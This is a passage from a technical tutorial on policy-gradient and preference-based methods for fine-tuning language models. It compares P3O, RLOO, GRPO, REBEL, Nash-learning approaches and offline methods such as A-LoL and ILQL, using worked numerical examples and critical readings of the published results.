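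| Advantages, critic predicts 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Scores after adding 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Advantages, critic still predicts 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Advantages, critic has learned to predict 6 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the outdated critic, sampling C makes C more likely, although it is one of the two worst completions. In the toy policy that picks each completion a quarter of the time, the average change in A's weight is still 0.5, because a baseline does not affect the average. But the variance rises from 0.34 to 7.53.

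If each token is an action and $\lambda$ is below 1, the shift changes the average update too. A shift of $\delta$ raises the advantage of token $t$ by $\lambda^{T-t}\delta$, so tokens near the end of the text are affected most. With $\lambda=0.95$ and a shift of 5, the advantage of the last token rises by 5, while that of a token 20 places earlier rises by only 1.8. An upward shift therefore favours short texts and a downward shift favours long ones, until the critic has learned the new level.

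Wu and colleagues mention constraining the reward model's average score to zero as one remedy. If the constraint applies only to the average over all prompts, average scores can still differ between prompts, and the critic has to learn each prompt's average from its text.

### Pairwise proximal policy optimisation

Wu and colleagues' own solution is pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O), which replaces the critic with a second completion. The derivation starts from the policy gradient for one prompt, with the expected reward as the baseline. That expectation is itself an average over completions, so one can write it with a second, independent sample $y_2$:

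$$\mathbb E_{y_1}\big[(r(y_1)-\mathbb E_{y_2}r(y_2))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)\big]=\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2}\big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)\big]$$

The two samples come from the same policy, so swapping their names changes nothing. Averaging the expression with its swapped version gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2}\Big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big]$$

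Any constant added to both completions' rewards cancels out. If the policy samples A and C, the update raises A's log-probability with a weight of 1.5 and lowers C's with the same weight, whether their scores are 3 and 0 or 8 and 5. P3O subtracts the KL penalty from each completion's reward before comparing them, so the update also uses only the difference between the two penalties.

To take several gradient steps on one batch, P3O multiplies each pair's term by the product of both completions' probability ratios, $\rho_1\rho_2$. This product varies even more than a single completion's ratio. For two completions like the earlier 200-token example, each with a ratio of 7.3, it is more than 50.

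Wu and colleagues propose two ways of clipping. Separate clipping applies PPO's rule to each completion's ratio in turn, treating the reward difference and the other completion's ratio as a fixed weight. Joint clipping limits the change in the relative probability of the two completions. With $g=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1)/\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$, its value $g_{\text{old}}$ under the sampling model, and the fixed weight $w=(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,\rho_1\rho_2$, the quantity to maximise is

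$$\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(w\,g,\;w\,\text{clip}(g,\;g_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\;g_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

The two rules can give different results. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$, and A has become 10% more likely while C has become 15% less likely. Both ratios are within the band of 0.8 to 1.2, so separate clipping allows the update to continue. But $g$ has grown by 0.26, so joint clipping stops it. If both completions instead become 50% more likely, separate clipping blocks any further rise in A, while joint clipping has no effect because their relative probability hasn't changed.

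The paper's invariance theorem states that, for any fixed set of prompts and completions, P3O and DPO make identical updates under equivalent rewards, while PPO does not, "given the same initialization of V". But if the two critics start $\delta(x)$ apart, as the rewards are, every temporal-difference residual is the same and so is every PPO update. This could easily happen in practice. A critic copied from a reward model whose output layer adds 5 to every score also starts 5 higher, and pretraining the critic, as VC-PPO does, would teach it most of the shift before the policy changes. The theorem identifies a real but temporary weakness of PPO with a badly initialised critic.

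### The P3O experiments

Wu and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the TL;DR summaries and models with 1 and 6 billion parameters on the HH dialogues. They compared P3O with PPO and with an online version of DPO, in which the policy generates two new completions and the reward model sets the probability that each is labelled the winner. They tried five learning rates for PPO and used the best one for all three methods. PPO's batches had twice as many prompts, with one completion each, so that all methods trained on the same number of completions.

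On HH, at the same KL divergence from the reference model, P3O with separate clipping reached a higher reward than PPO, and P3O with joint clipping reached a higher reward than online DPO. Both results held for both model sizes. On TL;DR, online DPO needed a 25% higher KL divergence than P3O to reach the same reward.

GPT-4 then judged answers to HH prompts from each method's highest-reward checkpoint. P3O with joint clipping won 57.0% of its comparisons with PPO and 69.3% of those with the starting model.

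| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL divergence per completion | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Average length in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

The 57.0% win rate comes from models at different distances from the reference model, so it is not evidence that P3O makes better use of a given KL budget. The reward model would predict about the same rate, since P3O's reward is 0.311 higher than PPO's and $\sigma(0.311)$ is 0.58. Its lead of 0.893 over the starting model corresponds to 0.71. (These are rough checks, because a win rate averages over prompts with different gaps.) The GPT-4 result therefore confirms that P3O's higher reward was genuine. Online DPO had nearly the same reward as P3O but won only 45.4% of their comparisons, perhaps because it had moved further from the reference model.

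The experiments do not test whether invariance to shifts caused the improvement. P3O also differs from PPO in that it has no critic, treats the completion as one action and clips differently. Wu and colleagues never shifted the rewards to see how each method's results changed.

When they tested clipping separately, it improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, mainly early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. The benefit was larger at higher learning rates, which fits the earlier finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that clipping hardly mattered when updates were small.

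### P3O and leave-one-out

With fresh samples, both probability ratios are 1, and P3O's gradient equals that of RLOO with two completions. RLOO gives A and C advantages of 3 and −3, and averaging over the two completions again gives weights of 1.5 and −1.5. The leave-one-out estimator is older than P3O. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) cites a version from 2019. In the P3O paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar pairwise gradient from 2020, developed for ranking search results.

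The equivalence extends to larger groups. Writing $g_i$ for $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, some algebra turns RLOO's average gradient over $k$ completions into

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}A_i^{\text{RLOO}}g_i=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

The right-hand side is P3O's gradient averaged over all pairs in the group, so RLOO with four completions already makes six comparisons per prompt. Wu and colleagues left extending P3O to more than two completions for future work, but RLOO provides this extension for fresh samples.

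Other methods share P3O's invariance. Any baseline that moves by the same amount as the rewards for its prompt cancels the shift, including those of RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and ReMax. The moving-average baseline does not cancel it, because it mixes prompts with different reward levels.

P3O and RLOO differ only when the trainer reuses a batch. An importance-weighted version of RLOO needs only the ratio of the completion being updated. P3O also uses the ratio of the other completion, so the baseline follows the current policy instead of the sampling model. Both gradients are correct on average before clipping, but P3O's additional ratio adds noise. Joint clipping is therefore the main new idea in P3O, and establishing its value would require a comparison with RLOO. Someone training on fresh completions with a scalar reward model has little reason to choose P3O over RLOO.

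### GRPO with two completions

When GRPO has only two completions and their rewards differ, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so the advantages are always 1 and −1. The update therefore uses only the order of the rewards.

When a learned reward model is used only to pick the higher-scoring completion, the size of the gap is discarded, so a near-even preference counts as much as a clear one. Over many pairs, a completion's average advantage becomes its chance of scoring higher than another sample minus its chance of scoring lower. In the toy policy, A, B, C and D get average advantages of 0.75, 0.25, −0.5 and −0.5, compared with 2, 0, −1 and −1 when the baseline is the true mean. B's score is average, but comparisons make it more likely because it beats C and D more often than it loses to A.

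Nothing is lost when answers are simply right or wrong. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested this case, having argued that GRPO works by contrasting good and bad answers and does not need a large group to estimate the baseline accurately. The algebra behind their argument also appears in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026). For a group with $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect answers, and with clipping ignored, the latter writes GRPO's gradient as

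$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{m+n}\,\big(\bar g^{+}-\bar g^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and incorrect answers. DPO's gradient also consists of such differences, with other positive weights. Hence the subtitle of *It Takes Two*, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". The resemblance is real but not specific to GRPO, since the pairwise formula above shows that RLOO has it too. DPO also normally works with stored pairs, and its weights depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

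On average, two-completion GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of $1-p$ and an incorrect one $-p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. Subtracting the exact baseline $p$ from the reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, would give the same advantages. Two-completion GRPO therefore drops the extra weight that ordinary GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts. Wu, Ma and colleagues regard this as a design choice and consider its merits an open question.

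In mathematical training of three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, groups of 2 completions kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, while using 12.5% of the completions and 21% of the training time. For example, the smaller Qwen model trained on MATH reached 69.3% accuracy on the MATH-500 test after 2.1 hours of training with groups of 2, and 70.2% after 8.5 hours with groups of 16.

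The 98.1% includes what the models could do before training, so it understates the difference. The third model, listed as DS-1.5B, solved 65% of MATH-500 before training. Across the five test sets, training with groups of 2 produced 85% of the improvement that groups of 16 did. On AIME 2025, the model went from 22.4% to 24.9% with groups of 2 and to 27.0% with groups of 16. Training with groups of 16 also used eight times as many completions, so the results don't separate the effect of group size from that of more data.

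Small groups have two further drawbacks, tied rewards and noise. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time produces equal rewards in 82% of pairs, and these pairs contribute no update. To avoid this, Wu, Ma and colleagues replaced tied pairs with newly sampled ones. In a longer run on MATH, this version did better than groups of 16 in less time. Small groups also make training noisier. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model fluctuated more with groups of 2 than with groups of 4 or 8. More prompts per batch can compensate, because the noise in an update also depends on the total number of completions.

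Wu, Ma and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work, so their results support small groups for tasks with checkable answers, but not for a preference reward model, whose scores also indicate how much better one text is than another. With such a model, RLOO can use two completions and keep the size of the difference between their scores.

### Fitting reward differences by regression

A policy gradient gives a direction for the update but not how far to move, so PPO and P3O need clipping. *REBEL* (2024) instead turns the update into a least-squares problem with a definite target.

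Suppose the learner wants to maximise the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible completion, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for all completions of a prompt, and it cancels when one takes the difference between two log ratios. REBEL therefore samples two completions, $y$ and $y'$, and minimises

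$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt also cancels. For A and C, with $\eta=0.1$, the loss is zero when A has become $e^{0.3}=1.35$ times as likely relative to C as it was before. If a gradient step overshoots, the next one moves the ratio back. In the toy policy, fitting all pairs perfectly would change the four probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.22. REBEL then collects new completions from the updated policy and repeats the procedure.

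REBEL's first gradient step from $\pi_t$ points in the same direction as RLOO's with two completions, so REBEL differs in how it reuses a batch. It needs neither a critic nor clipping. In experiments on language modelling and image generation, *REBEL* reports that the method matched and sometimes outperformed methods that are more complex or need more compute. The paper's conclusion raises the question of whether a preference model could supply the targets instead of a reward model.

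Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), from the 2024 paper by Flet-Berliac and colleagues, reaches nearly the same loss from another direction. It aims to optimise any reward, such as whether code passes its tests, on completions that may come from another model or from people. Let $\ell(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. For each pair, CoPG maximises

$$\Big(\big[R(y)-\tfrac\beta2\ell(y)\big]-\big[R(y')-\tfrac\beta2\ell(y')\big]\Big)\big(\ell(y)-\ell(y')\big)$$

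This looks like a policy gradient in which each completion's reward, less half the KL penalty, has the other's subtracted from it. Writing $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\ell$ for the two differences and completing the square turns it into

$$-\frac\beta2\Big(\Delta\ell-\frac{\Delta R}{\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{(\Delta R)^2}{2\beta}$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so CoPG is also a least-squares regression on reward differences. It has the same form as REBEL with $\eta=1/\beta$, except that CoPG measures the policy's change from the fixed reference model and REBEL measures it from the latest policy. CoPG's target is therefore the final optimum, while each round of REBEL takes a limited step. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that picks each toy completion a quarter of the time, CoPG's optimum gives A a probability of 0.81, B 0.11, and C and D 0.04 each.

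Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that this optimum matches that of the usual KL-penalised objective, whichever model generated the completions, provided that the data and the reference model cover the same set of possible texts. CoPG needs no probability ratios against the sampling model, so it can use texts whose sampling probabilities are unknown. When both completions come from the same source, the baseline must be that source's average penalised reward. Any constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged on-policy, but on other data a wrong one makes the policy imitate or avoid the dataset as a whole.

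CoPG's experiments used a toy bandit problem and a summarisation task with a learned reward model as the ground truth. The summarisation task can show how well a method maximises the reward model's score, but not whether people prefer the summaries.

### Preferences that form a cycle

RLOO, P3O, REBEL and CoPG all start from a score for each completion, but some preferences do not fit any set of scores. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a brief one (E), a detailed one (F) and a friendly one (G). One third of labellers rank them E, F, G, another third F, G, E, and the rest G, E, F. Each labeller is consistent, but as a group they prefer E to F, F to G and G to E, each by two to one. A score would have to satisfy $r(E)>r(F)>r(G)>r(E)$, which is impossible.

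With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives E, F and G the same score. That is harmless, but the fit also depends on which pairs the labellers compared. If they compared only E with F and F with G, the scores would be 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The reward model would then predict that people prefer E to G 80% of the time, although they actually prefer G 67% of the time. A policy trained on those scores would move towards E, and more comparisons of the same two pairs would not correct the error.

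*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a preference model that takes two completions and gives the probability that people prefer one to the other. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to write the answer that people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can do better by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, and is also called a von Neumann winner. In the example, this policy writes E, F and G a third of the time each.

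If a single answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. This happens when the preference probabilities come from a Bradley–Terry reward model with a unique highest score. Answer A, with its score of 3, would win the game, just as it wins under ordinary reward maximisation without a KL penalty. Training on win rates can therefore handle cycles only if the judge compares the two texts directly.

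In practice the game includes a KL penalty. With $\pi'$ as the opponent, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the payoff as

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a completion from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$.

### Training on win rates

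The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy plays against its current version and favours the completions that win more often:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

This is the same update as REBEL's, with the win rate in place of the reward. When preferences form a cycle, however, it overshoots the equilibrium. Suppose the policy writes E half the time and F and G a quarter of the time each. The win rates are 0.50 for E, 0.46 for F and 0.54 for G, so the policy moves towards G. Once G is common, F starts to win, and once F is common, E does. The probabilities circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, although their average over the whole run approaches it.

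*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves convergence for that average policy. (Its method is often called SPPO, but it is not the 2026 method of that name mentioned earlier.) In practice people deploy the last checkpoint, which the guarantee does not cover. Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, does guarantee convergence for the last policy. At each step, its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model, and the update starts from that mixture. This repeated pull towards the reference model damps the circling. The policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, so if the reference model strongly favours E, the result will lean towards E as well.

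The convergence results apply to idealised settings. Nash-MD's result is for a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every completion, and the self-play theorem assumes that each update can be solved exactly. For neural networks, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* describes a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD with a parameter that sets the opponent. At 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it plays against the model that generated the original data. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also aims for the equilibrium and uses an exponential update like the one above.

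Self-play preference optimisation turns the update into a regression. The policy writes $K$ completions per prompt, a judge compares them, and the share of wins gives each completion an estimated win rate $\hat P$. The next policy minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* squares only the win-rate term in its version of this loss, which would not be a regression. Unlike REBEL, this loss treats completions one at a time, so the normalising constant does not cancel. The loss uses $\tfrac12$ in its place. One can instead estimate the constant from $B$ further samples, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to $K\times B$.

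Under Bradley–Terry probabilities, the four toy completions have win rates against the policy of 0.82, 0.52, 0.33 and 0.33. With $\eta=1$, the targets for their log ratios are 0.32, 0.02, −0.17 and −0.17. A's target cannot exceed 0.5, however far ahead it is. This cap limits the damage if a reward model gives one completion a far too high score, but a judge that wrongly prefers a certain style can still mislead the policy.

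*S-SPPO* (2026) criticises the self-play method for using the judge's margin without calibration. Two answers that differ only in wording may receive a win rate far from one half, causing a large policy update over a trivial difference. *S-SPPO* adjusts the margin according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

### Pairwise judges in group training

A pairwise judge can also supply the rewards for RLOO or GRPO. The trainer samples a group of completions, has the judge compare every pair, and uses each completion's share of wins as its reward. Each comparison has one winner, so the group's mean reward is always ½. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update is the policy gradient for the self-play game. The smallest case is GRPO with two completions, where the advantages depend only on which completion wins.

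The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with group size. A reward model scores 16 completions in 16 passes, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, or 15,360 for a batch of 128 prompts. Language models used as judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Wu and colleagues randomised the order when they used GPT-4 to evaluate P3O. Judging each pair in both orders removes more of the bias but doubles the number of judgements to 240 per prompt.

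| Scheme for 16 completions | Judgements | Comparisons per completion |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | 15 |
| Each completion against one shared opponent from the group | 15 | 1 (15 for the opponent) |
| Eight separate pairs | 8 | 1 |

Schemes that use fewer comparisons give noisier rewards. If a completion's true win rate is 0.5, one comparison estimates it with a standard error of 0.5, and 15 comparisons against independently sampled opponents reduce that to 0.13. If one opponent is shared and happens to be very bad, nearly every other completion wins, and the comparisons provide little information about which is best.

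Win counts can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a judge ranks A, B, C and D in that order and must name a winner in each comparison. Their win shares are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. C and D have equal scores, so the judge's choice between them was random, yet D receives three times C's penalty. Four nearly identical completions would produce the same advantages if the judge ranked them consistently. A judge that reports the probability of each completion winning avoids much of this. The four win shares would then be 0.93, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.27, and subtracting ½ without dividing by the standard deviation would keep small differences small.

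The number of judgements also grows quadratically when a system searches for an equilibrium without training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples $N$ answers from the reference model, compares them in pairs and computes equilibrium probabilities for choosing among them, which takes on the order of $N^2$ judgements per prompt. Training on win rates also requires many judgements, but only during training. Afterwards, the policy writes one answer with no judge.

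Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much information a scalar reward model loses. It may lose cycles in the preferences, as well as differences that a judge can detect only by seeing both answers together. To measure the benefit, one could train one policy directly on a judge's win rates and another with RLOO on a reward model fitted to the same judgements. People would then compare the two policies' answers at equal KL divergence and equal total computation.

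## Learning from stored completions with scores

Pairwise methods need at least two completions of the same prompt. In much of the data that companies already hold, each prompt has only one completion, which the user rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that such records are more plentiful than paired comparisons and cheaper to collect. They train offline on a fixed list of triples $(x_i,y_i,R_i)$, each with a prompt, one completion and its score. The score can also come from a test suite or from a reward model run over old text.

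### Why PPO cannot simply run on such data

PPO needs the probability that the sampling model gave each token. These probabilities are unavailable if people wrote the text or if nobody recorded which model generated it.

Even when the original token probabilities are stored, clipping limits what PPO can learn from a fixed dataset. In ordinary training, each new batch resets every probability ratio to 1. With a fixed dataset, the ratios are never reset, so PPO can raise a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, for example, but no further. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) observed this on grade-school mathematics, where most of the data soon left the clipping range and PPO made little progress.

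The usual baselines are also missing, because RLOO and GRPO need other completions of the same prompt, and PPO's critic learns from the scores of text the current policy has just generated.

Importance weights can correct for the origin of the data in principle. Writing $\mu$ for whatever produced the stored completions, the policy gradient equals

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

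In practice, such whole-completion weights quickly become extreme, as in the earlier 200-token example. In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured these weights while training on the HH dialogues. Of the whole-completion weights, 66% were above 1.9 and 23% were below 0.1. Only about 11% fell in between, compared with 76% of single-token weights. The preferred responses in their test data averaged 47 tokens, and the weight of an answer that long passes 1.9 once its tokens are on average 1.4% more likely than before.

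### Advantage-Leftover Lunch

Baheti and colleagues designed Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL) for this setting. It treats a whole completion as one action, so each completion needs only one score and one advantage.

Training starts from a model fitted to the stored completions by maximum likelihood. A frozen copy serves as the reference model and also approximates the unknown $\mu$, because a model trained to imitate the data should assign each stored completion roughly the same probability as $\mu$ does.

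A-LoL then adds a small value network on top of the frozen reference model and trains it to predict the score of the reference model's own answer to a prompt. For HH, this took one sampled answer to each of 280 validation prompts and about ten minutes of training. The value estimate stays fixed afterwards, because tracking the changing policy would require new samples. (The method is therefore not strictly offline. A reward model can score those 280 new answers, but a log of user clicks cannot.)

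The advantage of a stored completion is its score minus the predicted value. A-LoL discards every item with a negative advantage, since imitating an answer worse than the reference model's usual one may not help. It trains on the rest with the update

$$\big(R(x,y)-V_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\;\text{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\Big)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

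Suppose a completion scores 0.60, the predicted value is 0.45, and training has made the completion 1.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The advantage is 0.15. With $\epsilon=0.2$, A-LoL clips the ratio from 1.4 to 1.2 and weights the gradient by $0.15\times1.2=0.18$. A completion of the same prompt that scores 0.30 has an advantage of −0.15, so A-LoL drops it before training begins.

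PPO's clipped term for the first completion is also 0.18, but there it is the value of the objective, which no longer changes with the policy, so the gradient is zero. A-LoL uses 0.18 as a multiplier on a gradient that continues to raise the completion's probability. Clipping in A-LoL therefore bounds the size of each step but doesn't limit how far the policy can move, much as in CISPO. Training stays stable because every weight is positive, which makes the procedure a form of weighted imitation. The cap is still necessary because a completion's weight grows as the completion becomes more likely. Without the cap, the loss soon turned into invalid numbers.

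The published algorithm also samples items in proportion to their advantage. An item with twice the advantage is therefore sampled twice as often and given twice the weight each time, so it has four times the influence.

### The variants

Reward LoL (R-LoL) uses the raw score instead of the advantage. The reference-free version of A-LoL sets the importance weight to 1. Despite its name, "A-LoL sequence" computes and clips a separate ratio for each token, while all tokens share the completion's advantage.

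A-LoL KL replaces the weight with a penalty, and its update as printed is

$$\big(R-V_{\text{ref}}\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model is frozen, so the second gradient is $\beta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the penalty effectively subtracts $\beta$ from every advantage. Using $k_1$ in the loss has the same fault, as described earlier, but on stored data the error doesn't average to zero. Completions with an advantage below $\beta$ become less and less likely. That may be why this variant became unstable late in some HH runs and broke down entirely on a commonsense reasoning task.

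### The test on HH

Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 143,000 HH conversations, with three random seeds per method. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training scores, and a larger reward model scored the answers to 8,207 test conversations. The table gives average test scores. The stored responses that people had preferred averaged 50.3.

| Method | Importance weight | Average score | Tokens per answer |
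|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 44.7 | 51 |
| Likelihood training | None | 51.9 | 43 |
| Score-weighted likelihood | None | 54.8 | 43 |
| R-LoL | Whole completion | 55.1 | 39 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | None | 56.4 | 41 |
| A-LoL | Whole completion | 57.3 | 42 |
| A-LoL sequence | Per token | 57.6 | 40 |
| A-LoL KL | None, penalty instead | 57.9 | 44 |
| DPO | – | 58.6 | 67 |

PPO collapsed to very short answers in this study and scored 48.0. DPO did best, though its results varied more between seeds than the A-LoL variants' did (a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.6).

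Continuing plain likelihood training on the same responses accounted for 7.2 points of A-LoL's 12.6-point gain over the reference model. Weighting the responses by score added 2.9 points, and replacing the scores with positive advantages added another 1.6. The importance weight, which makes A-LoL a policy-gradient method, added the last 0.9 points. It added 0.3 points to the version with raw scores.

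The large gain from likelihood training also casts doubt on using the reference model as a stand-in for $\mu$, because a model already fitted to the data should have had little left to learn from it. The measured weights raise the same doubt. Over samples from the reference model, the weights of any fixed policy average exactly 1. Here 66% exceeded 1.9, so the average before clipping was at least 1.25. Either the reference model did not match the data, or the policy had begun to memorise its training items. Since nearly nine in ten weights were at one of the clipping limits, the weighting mostly split completions into two groups, one counted 19 times as heavily as the other.

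A-LoL discarded about 33% of the training responses, although people had preferred each of them to an alternative. Many were worth discarding, since 26 of the 50 with the lowest advantages were unsafe and two more contained inappropriate opinions. In those cases, the labellers had apparently chosen the less bad of two bad answers. The experiment is not a pure test of learning from single scored completions, because A-LoL trained only on the preferred response in each pair, which human comparisons had identified.

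Human annotators compared each model's answers with the stored preferred responses. A-LoL sequence won 63.3% of the safety comparisons and DPO 53.5%, but on only 49 and 43 items, so the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. Counting ties as successes widens the gap to 78% against 58%, about two standard errors. On helpfulness, with 127 to 138 items per method, standard A-LoL won 53.5% and DPO 47.8%, a gap of about one standard error. The claim in the paper's abstract that people rated A-LoL models "more safe and helpful" is stronger than these human data support. In GPT-4's evaluation, A-LoL sequence had a clearer lead on helpfulness, winning 54.7% against 41.2% for DPO on about 250 items each, but its verdicts matched the human majority only 72% of the time.

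### Learning from downvoted replies

The same researchers trained a 355-million-parameter dialogue model on Reddit replies. One training set held 88,000 upvoted replies and the other held 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, predicted upvotes and variety of vocabulary. A-LoL sequence raised the reward from 2.93 to 3.28 with the upvoted data and from 2.87 to 3.18 with the downvoted data. It discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones.

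Baheti and colleagues take this as evidence that A-LoL can extract a useful signal from bad data. It can, but these data were bad mainly by a standard that the reward hardly measured, since a downvoted reply may still be fluent, safe and engaging. The score for predicted upvotes, which was the one most closely tied to the difference between the two datasets, was 0.57 for one model and 0.48 for the other. That gap accounts for nearly the whole difference in their total scores.

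### Weighted behaviour cloning and GOLD

Score-weighted likelihood, the third row in the HH table, is also known as weighted behaviour cloning. For each stored item it maximises

$$R(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

It is more than a heuristic. For any positive number $z$, $z\ge1+\log z$. Setting $z$ to the importance weight and multiplying by a non-negative score gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[R\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]+\text{constant}$$

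so the method raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the policy equals $\mu$ and gets looser as the two separate. A perfect fit gives each completion a probability proportional to $\mu$ times its score. For the toy completions A, B, C and D, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and equal shares of the data, the result is 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

Adding 5 to all four scores changes those probabilities to 0.33, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.21, so the method is a poor match for a reward model trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero. A-LoL avoids the problem only if its value network learns the right level for each prompt, which is doubtful with 280 training examples. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that dividing by the sampling model's probabilities would correct the bias in the logged data, but that this model is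 often unknown.

GOLD, from Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, treats the unknown sampling probability as a constant and weights each token by the policy's own probability for it. In the original, the rewards come from a model fitted to the demonstrations. For the HH and Reddit tests, Baheti and colleagues substituted a score for the whole completion, which gives the update

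$$R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\,u\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $u$ is a small lower limit. A token with a probability of 0.9 counts 18 times as much as one with 0.05. GOLD therefore concentrates on what the model already finds easy, which helps it ignore odd or mistaken demonstrations but costs variety. After training on the upvoted Reddit replies, 41% of the three-word sequences in GOLD's output were distinct, compared with 71% for A-LoL sequence. On HH it scored 54.5, about the same as weighted behaviour cloning.

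### Implicit language Q-learning

These methods imitate whole completions and cannot combine the good opening of one with the good ending of another. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), from Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, can do so because it learns a value for every token. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which fits two functions to the stored text by minimising

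$$\big(r_t+V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,y_t)\big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\kappa-\mathbf 1[Q(s_t,y_t)<V(s_t)]\big|\,\big(Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)\big)^2$$

(with no discounting). When $\kappa$ is above one half, the second loss penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high. If two equally common stored continuations of a prefix are worth 1 and 0, $V$ settles at 0.9 for $\kappa=0.9$, rather than at their average, 0.5. Training thus moves $V$ towards the value of the best continuation in the data without trying tokens absent from the data.

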